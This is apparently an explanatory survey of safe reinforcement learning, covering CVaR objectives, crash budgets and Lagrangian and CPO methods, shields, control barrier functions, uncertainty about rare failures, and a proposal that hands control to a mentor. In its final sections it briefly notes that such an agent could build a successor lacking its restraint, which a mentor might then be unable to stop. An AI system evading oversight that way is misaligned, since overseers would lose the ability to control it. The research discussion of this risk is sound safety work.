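Luo and Delage tested the method in a maze with a random reward on the short path, at α = 0.1 and with only 20 episodes per update. Over ten runs, the method quickly settled on the long path, while the ordinary CVaR policy gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return Capping earned high returns but did not find the long path in every run.

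That comparison may understate how well Return Capping can work. Luo and Delage used the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had found to work poorly in mazes. They also did not reuse episodes for several updates, which the original version does.

No one has proven that the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage suggest reducing ω to zero during training, so that the final stage uses the ordinary CVaR policy gradient, which has convergence guarantees. Training can still converge to a poor policy under those guarantees, so the quantile term has to bring the agent to a good policy before ω reaches zero.

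### What each method needs

Several methods can now find the long path, but they need different information and different kinds of access to the simulator:

| Method | Result in the mazes | What the designer must know or control |
|---|---|---|
| CeSoR | Finds the long path in the original maze | The probability of a guard and the average fee during training |
| Mixture policy | Finds an 11-step safe path | A good risk-neutral policy, which the researchers supplied in the maze |
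| Return Capping | Finds the long path in six runs out of six without the step-cost limit, but less consistently in a later test | A suitable minimum cap, such as one based on the return from doing nothing |
| Mean minus CVaR deviation | Finds the safe path under four reward distributions | How much weight to give the penalty |
| CVaR with quantile gradients | Settles on the long path over ten runs | No control of the simulator or ready-made policy, but a suitable ω |

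For a designer who cannot change the simulator, quantile gradients and Return Capping have the strongest evidence. Quantile gradients need less prior knowledge, while Return Capping has succeeded in a maze built to make the short path more tempting. Luo and Delage left CeSoR out of their tests because it requires control of the environment, and they left the mixture out of the maze because it starts with the optimal risk-neutral policy. Their results therefore do not show whether quantile gradients would beat either method in the maze.

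Control of the simulator matters more when the danger is rare. A guard who appears in one episode in five turns up about four times in a batch of 20. If the guard appeared once in 10,000 episodes, CeSoR's training run of 100,000 episodes would include only about ten guards under the original settings. CeSoR's sampler could make guards more common, but the other methods would have to learn from those few encounters. They cannot learn to avoid a hazard that never occurs in training.

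## Limits on failure: constraints, shields and safety filters

A designer who sets a failure penalty or a risk level α has to work out what failure rate will result. With a constraint, the designer sets the highest acceptable failure rate, and the agent maximizes return within that limit.

### A budget for crashes

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) has a second signal besides the reward, the cost. The agent maximises expected return over the policies that keep the expected total cost within a budget d:

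maximise E[return], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

The standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) extended its framework to neural-network agents. The cost can measure wear, energy or time spent near people. If it is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 for everything else, an episode's total cost is either 0 or 1. The expected cost is then the probability of failure, and the budget is the failure rate that the designer permits.

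Suppose the car's owner limits the probability of failure to 5 per cent on the larger driving map of Löhr and colleagues. The optimal policy again chooses at random between the two routes, taking the shortcut on about 37 per cent of trips (0.05 / 0.135). Its mean return is about 166, which is 2 points more than the detour's.

The Lagrange multiplier λ turns the budget into a price per unit of cost:

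score = E[return] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

The two routes score equally at λ = 40, the same extra penalty that made them equal when F rose from 40 to 80. The multiplier is also the value of a looser budget, since each extra percentage point of permitted crashes adds 0.4 points per trip.

The multiplier is 40 for any budget between 0 and 13.5 per cent. An owner who thinks the rewards understate the harm of a crash by less than 40 points should therefore always take the shortcut, and one who thinks they understate it by more should never take it. A 5 per cent budget makes sense only for an owner who cannot say how many points to deduct for a crash, or who must meet a crash rate that an insurer or regulator has set.

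An expected-cost limit restricts catastrophes but does not forbid them. Over 1,000 trips, the optimal policy wrecks about 50 cars, and wrecking fewer would lower its expected return. The limit also applies only to the average. Suppose half the trips start from a second depot, where the detour takes 60 extra steps instead of 45. Skipping the detour saves more steps there, so the optimal policy takes risks only on trips from that depot. All the crashes then occur on those trips, at a rate of 10 per cent.

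Achiam and colleagues constrain the discounted cost, which gives later crashes less weight and so loosens the limit. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 per cent allows a true crash rate of about 7.9 per cent. At γ = 0.95, the car can take the shortcut every time and stay within the limit.

### Learning the multiplier

An algorithm that does not know the right multiplier can learn it during training. Lagrangian methods repeat three steps:

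1. Run a batch of episodes and measure the average return and cost.
2. Change the policy to increase return minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was over the budget and lower it if the cost was under, but never below zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

Here η is a learning rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes only a small change to a standard policy-gradient program, because the program subtracts λ times an action's effect on cost from its effect on return.

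On the driving map, suppose λ starts at zero, η is 10, and the car switches immediately to whichever route scores higher. The shortcut is 0.085 over the budget, so λ rises by 0.85 per round and takes about 47 rounds to reach 40, when the car first tries the detour. At 100 trips per round, the car crashes about 635 times before then. The crash rate then drops to zero, λ falls by 0.5 per round, and the car soon returns to the shortcut.

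From then on it alternates, taking the shortcut in 37 per cent of rounds, so the average crash rate over all rounds meets the budget exactly. But the crash rate in any one round is either 13.5 per cent or zero, and the final policy depends on when training stops. A larger η would shorten the first phase and make λ swing more widely.

Real policies change gradually, which adds a delay, so λ can overshoot. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) points out that the multiplier has to learn more slowly than both the policy and its value estimates, and that three learning speeds are hard to tune together. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the oscillation to the form of the update. It adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a controller that uses only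 the past reacts late. They add two terms:

λ = K₁ × (sum of past excess cost) + K₂ × (current excess cost) + K₃ × (recent rise in cost)

The second term responds to a violation immediately, and the third responds while the cost is still rising. Adding these terms reduced violations during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances acting on the cost so that the controller can cancel them. Its formula includes both the ordinary update and the three-term version as special cases. All its tests were in simulation.

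If the budget is zero, λ can never fall, because the average cost can never be below zero. Every exploratory crash raises λ, and the agent ends up with the same difficulties as one trained with a fixed penalty that is too large.

### Reaching a randomised optimum

No value of λ makes 37 per cent the best share of shortcuts, however well an algorithm controls it, just as no fixed penalty does. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that algorithms of this kind generally need averaging to converge, and it proves its results for mixtures of policies. To use such a mixture, the car would store the policies from many rounds and draw one at random before each trip, which is awkward if each policy is a large neural network.

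Another approach is to give the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random. With a bonus of weight 1 on the entropy of the route choice (a measure of its randomness), the share of shortcuts is 1 / (1 + e^(0.135λ − 5.4)). This share is 37 per cent when λ is about 44, and changing λ by 1 then moves the share by only about 3 percentage points. The car can now settle on the mixture instead of jumping between extremes. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses a Lagrangian with an entropy term of this kind.

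*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that the final policy itself converges for two algorithms. One adds a regularising term, and the other uses "optimistic" updates of the policy and multiplier. Convergence does not limit the number of crashes during training.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy during training within the budget. Each update works as follows:

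1. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes and estimates how much each action changes the return and the cost, compared with the current policy's usual behaviour.
2. It uses these estimates to predict the return and cost of similar policies.
3. Among all policies within a small distance δ of the current one, it picks the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is within the budget. This neighbourhood is the trust region.
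4. It checks the result against the sampled episodes and shortens the step if the new policy would break the limit.
5. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, it takes a step that only reduces cost.

The predictions have the right value and slope at the current policy (*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2026), so they are reliable for small steps. CPO also calculates its multiplier from scratch at each update, so there is no accumulated multiplier to lag behind the agent's behaviour. On the driving map, it could in principle stop at 37 per cent because the limit blocks any further move towards the shortcut.

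Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the budget:

expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average change in cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old policy's. The bound is too loose to guarantee much. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 14, but a probability of failure cannot exceed 1. The practical algorithm adds a safety margin by including in the cost the agent's estimated chance of entering an unsafe state soon, as well as the cost of entering one.

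In some experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In others, they collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to its limit in every task. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end but often over- or under-corrected before that. On a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method appeared safe until about the 350th update. The robot then learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot within its limit but substantially reduced its return.

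*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, found the opposite order for safety. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, while methods related to CPO kept a high reward but broke the limits more, especially on robots with many joints. The approximations in steps 2 and 3 may be less accurate for those robots. Lagrangian methods, however, struggled to earn reward with robot arms.

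A later variant, C-TRPO, builds the constraint into the measure of distance between policies, so updates become more conservative near the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), C-TRPO still needs a separate recovery step for policies that have become unsafe.

### Limits on the tail and on every state

An expected-cost limit can miss rare disasters when the cost varies in size, like a repair bill, instead of being 0 or 1. One driving policy might cause 5 points of damage on every trip, while another causes 100 points on one trip in 20 and none on the rest. Both have an expected cost of 5. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds some threshold. If at most 1 per cent of trips may exceed 50 points, the constraint allows the first policy and rejects the second.

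A limit on the tail of cost also distinguishes the two policies. *TRC* (2023) uses a trust region like CPO's but limits the CVaR of cost, the average of the highest fraction α of costs. At α = 0.1, this is 5 points for the first policy and 50 for the second. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a chance constraint is the same as an expected-cost limit, while a CVaR limit is stricter. Keeping the CVaR below 0.05 at α = 0.1 then requires a crash rate below 0.5 per cent.

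All of these limits apply to whole episodes. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that an expected total spreads the danger at one moment over the whole episode. A car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every step, because a collision can happen in one.

State-wise constraints therefore apply to every state the agent visits. Reachability methods check them by calculating the worst safety margin that the agent will ever have from each state onwards:

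worst margin from s = min(margin at s, worst margin from the next state)

Reachability methods estimate the smallest margin the agent will have from a safety limit at any point in its future. If this margin is negative, the agent will eventually break the limit, even if it is safe now. The states from which some policy can keep the margin at zero or above form the viability kernel in the theory of failure penalties. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) trains a separate Lagrange multiplier on the constraint for each state, usually as the output of a neural network. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a proof that RCRL converges, though only to a local optimum, if the value estimates learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest.

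On the driving map, a state-wise limit rules out the hazard belt at any budget, because each cell in the belt may wreck the car. If every route carries some chance of a crash, such a limit is impossible to meet. RCRL assumed a deterministic environment. Lin and colleagues describe a successor, RESPO, that accounts for randomness by estimating the probability of a future violation, which again permits some failure.

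### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. For every available action, it calculates the probability of staying safe for the next h steps if the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. The shield allows an action if this probability is at least 1 − θ. If no action passes, it allows only those that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

The shield's effect depends heavily on the lookahead h. Suppose θ is 5 per cent and the car reaches the edge of the hazard belt, which is twelve cells deep. With h = 4, the risk over the next four steps is never more than 1 − 0.988⁴, or 4.7 per cent, so the shield allows every step and the car crosses the whole belt with a 13.5 per cent chance of a crash. With h = 5 or more, the shield stops the car after the fourth cell, because going into the fifth and then retreating would involve entering five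 hazardous cells, a risk of 5.9 per cent.

A longer lookahead does not always help, because this kind of shield does not count risks the agent has already taken. If strips of safe ground divided the belt into three parts, each four cells deep, the shield would let the car through all three at any lookahead, even though the whole trip would have a 13.5 per cent chance of a crash.

A shield has traditionally needed the full transition probabilities to make these calculations. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield needs to be given which states can follow which, and which are unsafe, but it estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience. Every 1,000 episodes it recalculates a range for each probability and, by default, uses the worst values in those ranges.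 If the limit is 20 per cent, it therefore forbids an action whose estimated risk ranges from 10 to 30 per cent.

They tested it on five small tasks, with 100 training runs for each setting. The *crossroads* task is about deferred risk. The agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other earns more but can end in an unsafe state. In the *gravity* task, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints around a gravity well that can pull it in. With θ at 5 per cent, the final policies had these average rewards and probabilities of an unsafe episode:

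| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads reward | Crossroads unsafe | Gravity reward | Gravity unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

On the crossroads, a shield with a lookahead of 75 steps or less was no better than no shield. If the 40 per cent risk were spread evenly along the road, it would exceed the 5 per cent limit within eleven steps, and even a short lookahead would detect it. Most of the danger therefore presumably comes near the end of the road, and by the time the shield could detect it, the agent had no other road to take. A longer lookahead solved this problem but reduced the reward in the gravity task, where there was no clear point at which to stop extending it.

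The gravity task also shows how much reward is lost when the shield has to learn the probabilities. With a shield that used the true values, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 at a 4.5 per cent risk. With the learned shield, it earned less than half of that at about the same risk. Without any shield, it earned 30.35 and ended 99.2 per cent of its episodes in an unsafe state.

θ is not a ceiling on the failure rate. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe despite the 5 per cent limit, because the shield could seldom find an action that met the limit and mostly fell back on the least bad ones. The agent also took 5 per cent of its actions at random during training, and these bypassed the shield. When Brorholt and colleagues made the random actions obey the shield too, agents in two of the tasks missed better routes, since the shield had no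 data with which to clear them.

Some agents do not know their whole environment in advance. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) assume only that an agent can recognise unsafe states within a fixed number of steps, as a robot with short-range sensors might. The agent estimates the risk over that distance and prefers safer actions when the risk is too high. A robot at the crossroads would need to see all the way down a road to judge the risk of taking it.

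### Learning when to use an emergency controller

Lin and colleagues split the agent's decision in two. A regular controller picks the action for the task, and an emergency controller picks a protective mode. The emergency controller ignores the task reward and maximises the long-run rate of survival:

survival rate = limit of (1/n) × ln P(no unsafe state in n steps)

A car that repeatedly takes the shortcut has a rate of about −0.0016 per step, and one that takes the detour has a rate of zero, the highest possible. This objective would rank the detour first however much more return the shortcut offered. The calculation is a form of entropic risk, because it takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The emergency controller is also designed on the assumption that the regular controller will choose the most dangerous action, so its protection does not depend on the regular controller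 choosing safe ones. The safety estimates are updated quickly, and the task estimates, which build on them, are updated more slowly.

The first test was a five-by-five grid with three unsafe cells between the start and the goal. In normal mode, a move went in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time. In shield mode this fell to 60 per cent, but the agent stayed where it was whenever a move would have taken it into an unsafe cell. The second test was a simulated driving task from Safety Gymnasium, simplified to 169 safe states, with eight overlapping hazards between the car and its goal.

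Over 100 training runs in each test, the final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and a substantial probability of reaching the goal. RCRL and RESPO had high violation probabilities and reached the goal less often.

The result of zero violations is less impressive because shield mode blocks every unsafe move by construction. The algorithm had to learn to choose shield mode, not how to avoid hazards. This was still difficult, since the two other methods had the same modes and often used them poorly. The result also covers only trained policies with exploration switched off. During training the agent chose its mode at random 10 per cent of the time, and Lin and colleagues did not count the resulting violations. Their proof likewise applies only to the policy that training approaches in the limit, and it requires a protective action that is completely safe in every state.

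### Control barrier functions

A shield works well when it has a short list of actions to check. Robots usually choose from a continuous range of speeds and directions, so they can use a control barrier function, which adjusts an unsafe command instead of rejecting it.

The designer first writes a function h(q) of the robot's position q that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. The robot's velocity v must then satisfy

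∇h(q) · v ≥ −α × h(q)

where the left-hand side is the rate at which the distance changes. (The constant α here has nothing to do with the level of CVaR.) The rule makes the robot slow down as it gets closer. If α is 2 per second, it may approach an obstacle at up to 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres.

If the policy's command breaks the rule, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it. Writing a for ∇h(q) and b for −αh(q), the corrected velocity is

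v_safe = v + (b − a · v) × a / |a|²

If a robot half a metre from a wall tries to approach it at 1.5 metres per second while drifting sideways, its speed towards the wall is cut to 1 metre per second and its sideways speed is unchanged.

The filter requires no probabilities, but it does require the location of the boundary and how each command changes the distance to it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rule keeps a simplified model of the robot safe in a simulation with time steps, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. In this model the robot's position just follows the commanded velocity, so the proof does not cover a robot whose feet slip.

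When the distance itself is uncertain, the filter needs a wider margin. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), which studies driving among other vehicles, applies the barrier to the CVaR of the safety margin. If the margin is normally distributed with a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the filter uses the average of the worst tenth of cases, about 1.1 metres. The filter also requires a larger margin when the car's estimate of the situation is less certain.

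### Training with a filter and removing it afterwards

To keep the agent from relying on the filter, Yang and colleagues combine it with a penalty that the agent pays whenever the filter has to intervene. They tested each part separately in a simulated task, where an agent had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The success rates over 1,000 test layouts were:

| Training | Filter on after training | Filter off after training |
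|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The agents trained with the filter alone did worse without it than agents that never had any protection. They had presumably learned to head straight for the goal and rely on the filter to keep them out of danger.

Most of the safety that remained without the filter came from the penalty. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent is within sampling error for 1,000 layouts. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, the gap widened to 91.7 against 87.6 per cent, which is better evidence that the filter had a lasting effect. They also found that agents trained with the filter learned faster and avoided collisions during training.

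They then trained a policy in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran it on the real machine with no filter and no further training. When commands would have sent the robot into obstacles, it changed its speed to avoid them. It climbed stairs with 14-centimetre steps indoors and similar ones outdoors, without a camera view of the stairs. It also climbed 30-centimetre steps, while a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet on the edges and stumbled. These runs were demonstrations, and the paper gives no failure rate for the robot.

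The filter was left off because a humanoid has little computing time to spare, and because a filter that treats the robot's noisy estimates of its own position as exact can make errors. In the simulated task, where the position was known, switching the filter off raised the share of unsuccessful runs from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

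## Acting when the probability of failure is unknown

Penalties, risk-averse objectives and crash budgets all depend on the probability of failure, which an agent usually has to estimate from experience. Researchers therefore distinguish known risk, or aleatoric uncertainty, from unknown risk, or epistemic uncertainty. Rolling a fair die is a known risk because only the outcome is uncertain. If the die may be loaded, the odds are uncertain too. More data reduces unknown risk but not known risk.

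CVaR by itself measures only known risk. If an agent's records contain no crashes, there are no bad returns to average, so its CVaR looks as good as its mean.

### Why rare failures are hard to learn

A hazard with probability p appears about once in 1/p tries. If a shortcut wrecks the car on one trip in 1,000, the first crash comes after 1,000 trips on average, but 37 per cent of cars would complete 1,000 trips without one. An agent with no crashes on record would estimate the crash probability as zero.

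A clean record does rule out high crash rates. Setting the chance of n safe trips in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5 per cent gives the highest crash probability that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true crash rate is one in 1,000 trips, then even after 1,000 trips without a crash, a rate of 0.3 per cent, three times the true rate, can't be ruled out with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 2,995 trips without a crash. Estimating the rate to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100 crashes, or about 100,000 trips.

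The evidence required grows roughly in proportion to the loss from a failure. On the larger driving map, 19 clean trips are enough to put the crash rate below the break-even probability of 15.3 per cent. If the penalty for a crash were 44,700 points instead of 40, the break-even probability would be one in 1,000, and the car would need 2,995 clean trips. Designers can make a danger more common in a simulator, but only if they already know about it.

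### Planning with every plausible probability

Löhr and colleagues tested whether an agent can stay safe before it has that evidence. On their small map, the hazard is a block of cells three deep and two wide, and each cell wrecks the car 10 per cent of the time. The agents planned from a fixed record, as they did on the larger map. This record held 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell and k of each hazardous one, with k ranging from 1 to 50. The researchers generated 150 records for each k.

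Two of the three agents used point estimates, meaning that they took the crash frequency in the record as the true probability. One of these maximised the mean return and the other maximised CVaR at α = 0.1. The third agent also used CVaR at α = 0.1, but considered a whole range of crash probabilities for each cell. It built the range as follows:

1. Find the probability that fits the record best. For c crashes in k observations, this is c/k.
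2. For any other probability p, calculate how likely it makes the record, p^c (1 − p)^(k − c), and divide by the same quantity for the best fit.
3. Keep every p for which this ratio is at least 0.15.

One crash in eight observations gives a range of 0.8 to 44 per cent for the probability of a crash. With no crashes in k observations, the upper limit is 1 − 0.15^(1/k), which is 85 per cent after one observation, 21 per cent after eight and 9 per cent after twenty. A cut-off of 0.05 instead of 0.15 would give the 3/n rule. Löhr and colleagues call the resulting set of probabilities a credal set. The agent scores each route by its CVaR under the probabilities in the set that are worst for that route.

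| Agent | Small map | Larger map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return, point estimates | Crashes in about 27% of drives | Takes the shortcut at every k and crashes in about 13% of drives |
| CVaR, point estimates | Crosses the hazard while few crashes are on record | Takes the shortcut up to k = 67, crosses the hazard in 73% of runs at k = 90, and is safe from k = 167 |
| CVaR, all plausible probabilities | Never crashes | Never crashes, and takes the detour from k = 1 |

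The point estimates are misleading partly because the agent can choose among them. A cell where one car in ten crashes has a 43 per cent chance of showing no crashes in eight observations. The hazard is two cells wide, so a planner can steer through whichever cells happen to have no recorded crashes. The mean-maximising agent sometimes took a 10-step detour through four hazardous cells to avoid one with a recorded crash. Its average return was 19.1, compared with 20.4 for the direct shortcut.

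The larger map has 329 hazardous cells, so there are many more to choose from that have had no crash by chance. With a 1.2 per cent risk in each, about 45 per cent of the hazardous cells should have no crash on record at k = 67, and about 13 per cent at k = 167.

The third agent's perfect record is good evidence that it refuses an unproven route, but no evidence that it can recognise a safe one. By the formulas above, it would have taken the detour at every k in the experiment even if the hazardous cells had been harmless. The shortcut would score higher only after about 80 clean observations of each hazardous cell on the small map, where the largest k was 50, and about 900 on the larger map, where the largest k was 400.

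The agent also needs an alternative that it knows well. Even after 1,000 crash-free observations of each ordinary cell, the worst plausible chance of a crash somewhere on the small map's detour is 4.6 per cent. If the agent had instead seen every cell on both routes just 20 times, always without a crash, that chance would be higher for the detour (91 per cent) than for the shortcut (49 per cent) because the detour crosses more cells, and the pessimistic agent would choose the shortcut.

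### Forgetting a disaster

An agent that has crashed often enough to learn about a hazard can still forget it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in DQN, which trains its value network on a buffer of stored experience. The forgetting happens in a cycle:

1. The agent has many accidents, and the network learns low values for the states that lead to them.
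2. The agent avoids those states, so its new experience contains no accidents.
3. The old accidents drop out of the buffer. If the buffer keeps everything, they shrink to a tiny share of it.
4. Training on other states changes the parameters that all states share, and the values near the hazard drift until the agent goes back there.

Increasing the penalty for an accident does not stop the cycle, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the accident. A table of values avoids this problem because each state has its own entry, which updates to other states do not overwrite.

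Lipton and colleagues built a deliberately easy game to show the effect. The player earns more per step the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes past the edge. The solution is to move left above a certain height and right below it. DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, which takes the player over the edge.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. This fear model has its own store of the states that came just before each catastrophe, and it trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, however rare the dangerous ones have become. The main network then learns from a reduced target:

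target = reward + value of the next state − λ × fear of the next state

Here λ is a fixed number, the fear factor, and has nothing to do with a Lagrange multiplier.

Subtracting the fear penalty could lead the agent to a worse policy, so Lipton and colleagues bound how much reward it can lose. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. The penalty then lowers that policy's average reward by at most λε per step. The best policy under the reduced rewards must do at least as well, so its average reward is at most λε below that of the original best policy.

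With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.005 per step, which is negligible. In the hill game λ was 40, so the same ε would allow a loss of 0.4 out of a possible 1. The bound is not useful for the driving map, because the policy with the highest mean return spends 12 of its 91 steps in the hazard belt. Intrinsic fear is a remedy for forgetting, but where the best policy runs a real risk, it works like any other penalty and may change the route.

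In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. A simpler remedy, replaying stored catastrophes more often, did no better than plain DQN. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the results depended on how long before a fall the fear began. On the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only five moves before the pole fell, too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore trained it on the last 20 moves.

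Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in all three. In Asteroids it also reduced the number of lives lost, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before. They suggest that the agent may have found a policy that trades lives for points. The fear model must be trained on examples of catastrophes before it can predict them, so it cannot protect an agent from its first one.

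### Hazards that move after training

An agent can remember every accident and still fail if the hazard moves after training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of this. An agent crosses a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. It trains on a single layout and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower.

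After a million training steps, two standard algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, had average test returns of −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The agents could observe the lava's new position, but training had never required them to use that information because the same moves had always worked.

Training the agent to maximize CVaR on the original layout would not have helped. Moves in that grid are deterministic, so a fixed route has the same return each time and its CVaR equals its mean at every α. Leike and colleagues suggest either a policy that senses the lava and steers around it, or one that stays as far from the lava as possible during training. They ruled out training on many different layouts because a shifted bridge would then no longer be unfamiliar to the agent.

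Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, get caution from disagreement between neural networks. They train a large number of networks to predict rewards, each from a different random starting point. The networks agree on familiar situations, where the data settles the answer, and often disagree on new ones. The agent then repeats two steps:

1. Draw N of the networks at random and average the k lowest reward predictions.
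2. Adjust the policy to do better under that average.

This approximates CVaR at α = k/N, applied to uncertainty about the rewards rather than to randomness. With k = 1 and N = 20, α is 0.05.

The first test used images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1 point, and asking for help always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed the agent pictures of clothing, without telling it that anything had changed or that asking for help was the cautious choice. An ordinary agent picks the option with the highest predicted reward, and at least one of the ten labels usually has a high predicted reward by chance, so it asked for help on less than 2 per cent of the pictures. The most cautious agent asked on 89 per cent of them when it worked out a policy for each picture separately. When shown letters, it asked for help on 68 per cent, and most of its guesses were on letters that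 look like digits, such as o and s. It still asked for help on less than 2 per cent of familiar digits.

Agents were much less cautious when one policy had to cover all the new pictures at once. The most cautious agent asked for help on 29 per cent of clothing pictures and at most 6 per cent of let
 pictures. A network that predicts badly for one picture may predict well for another, so averaging over many pictures hides most of the disagreement between networks.

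The agent also needs enough ordinary experience to learn which action is safe. When the rewards were noisy and the networks trained on only 1 per cent of the digits, greater risk aversion did not make the agent more cautious, because the networks had not learned that asking for help reliably gives a reward of 0.25. With 10 per cent of the digits, the link between risk aversion and caution was stronger than with the full set.

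A driving task comes closer to the lava problem. The car earns a point for each space it moves forward and loses points for leaving the road or hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appear only on the shoulders of the road during training, but on the road afterwards. The less cautious agents almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. More cautious agents drove more slowly, and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalized the collision penalty from the shoulder to the road, and an agent that plans for the worst few predictions takes those networks into account.

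This works only if the training data contains some sign of the danger. If the car had never hit anything on the shoulder, the networks would have had no collision to generalise from. The method also assumes that the agent knows how the new environment responds to its actions and is unsure only about the rewards. On the driving map of Löhr and colleagues, the agent is unsure whether the car will crash, so the method does not apply there as it stands. It has been run only on small tasks where the agent can evaluate each policy exactly.

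### Handing control to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that treats novelty as a sign of danger. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from change and much to lose, which is why the name refers to golden handcuffs.

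The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected value. If that value falls to −1 or below, a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted program, takes over. A mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

The trigger is simple to work out. Suppose the agent gives probability q to receiving −L on every step from now on. Its value, scaled to an average per step, can then be at most

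(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q

which reaches −1 when q = 2 / (L + 1). With L = 1,999, a one-in-1,000 suspicion of permanent disaster is enough to call the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. They also prove that it will never be the first to cause an event that a short enough program can recognise. If that program is K bits long, the guarantee requires L to be at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L required, so the protection is best against disasters that are simple to describe. A mentor needs to know a safe action but does not need to recognise disasters.

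The theory does not yet give a working system. No computer can run the agent because it averages over all possible programs, and there are no experiments. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who then took over the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent does not distinguish between the two, so it may be unable to achieve results that its mentors could not.

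Löhr and colleagues measured the tradeoff in a simulated hospital, where a program decides whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The training data contained very few examples of one group of patients with sepsis. Planning for every plausible probability cut the average cost of the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. That increase is modest, but it depended on how the researchers built the set of probabilities. When they derived the set from disagreement among ten networks, the same decision rule sent nearly every patient to intensive care, at roughly three times the average cost.

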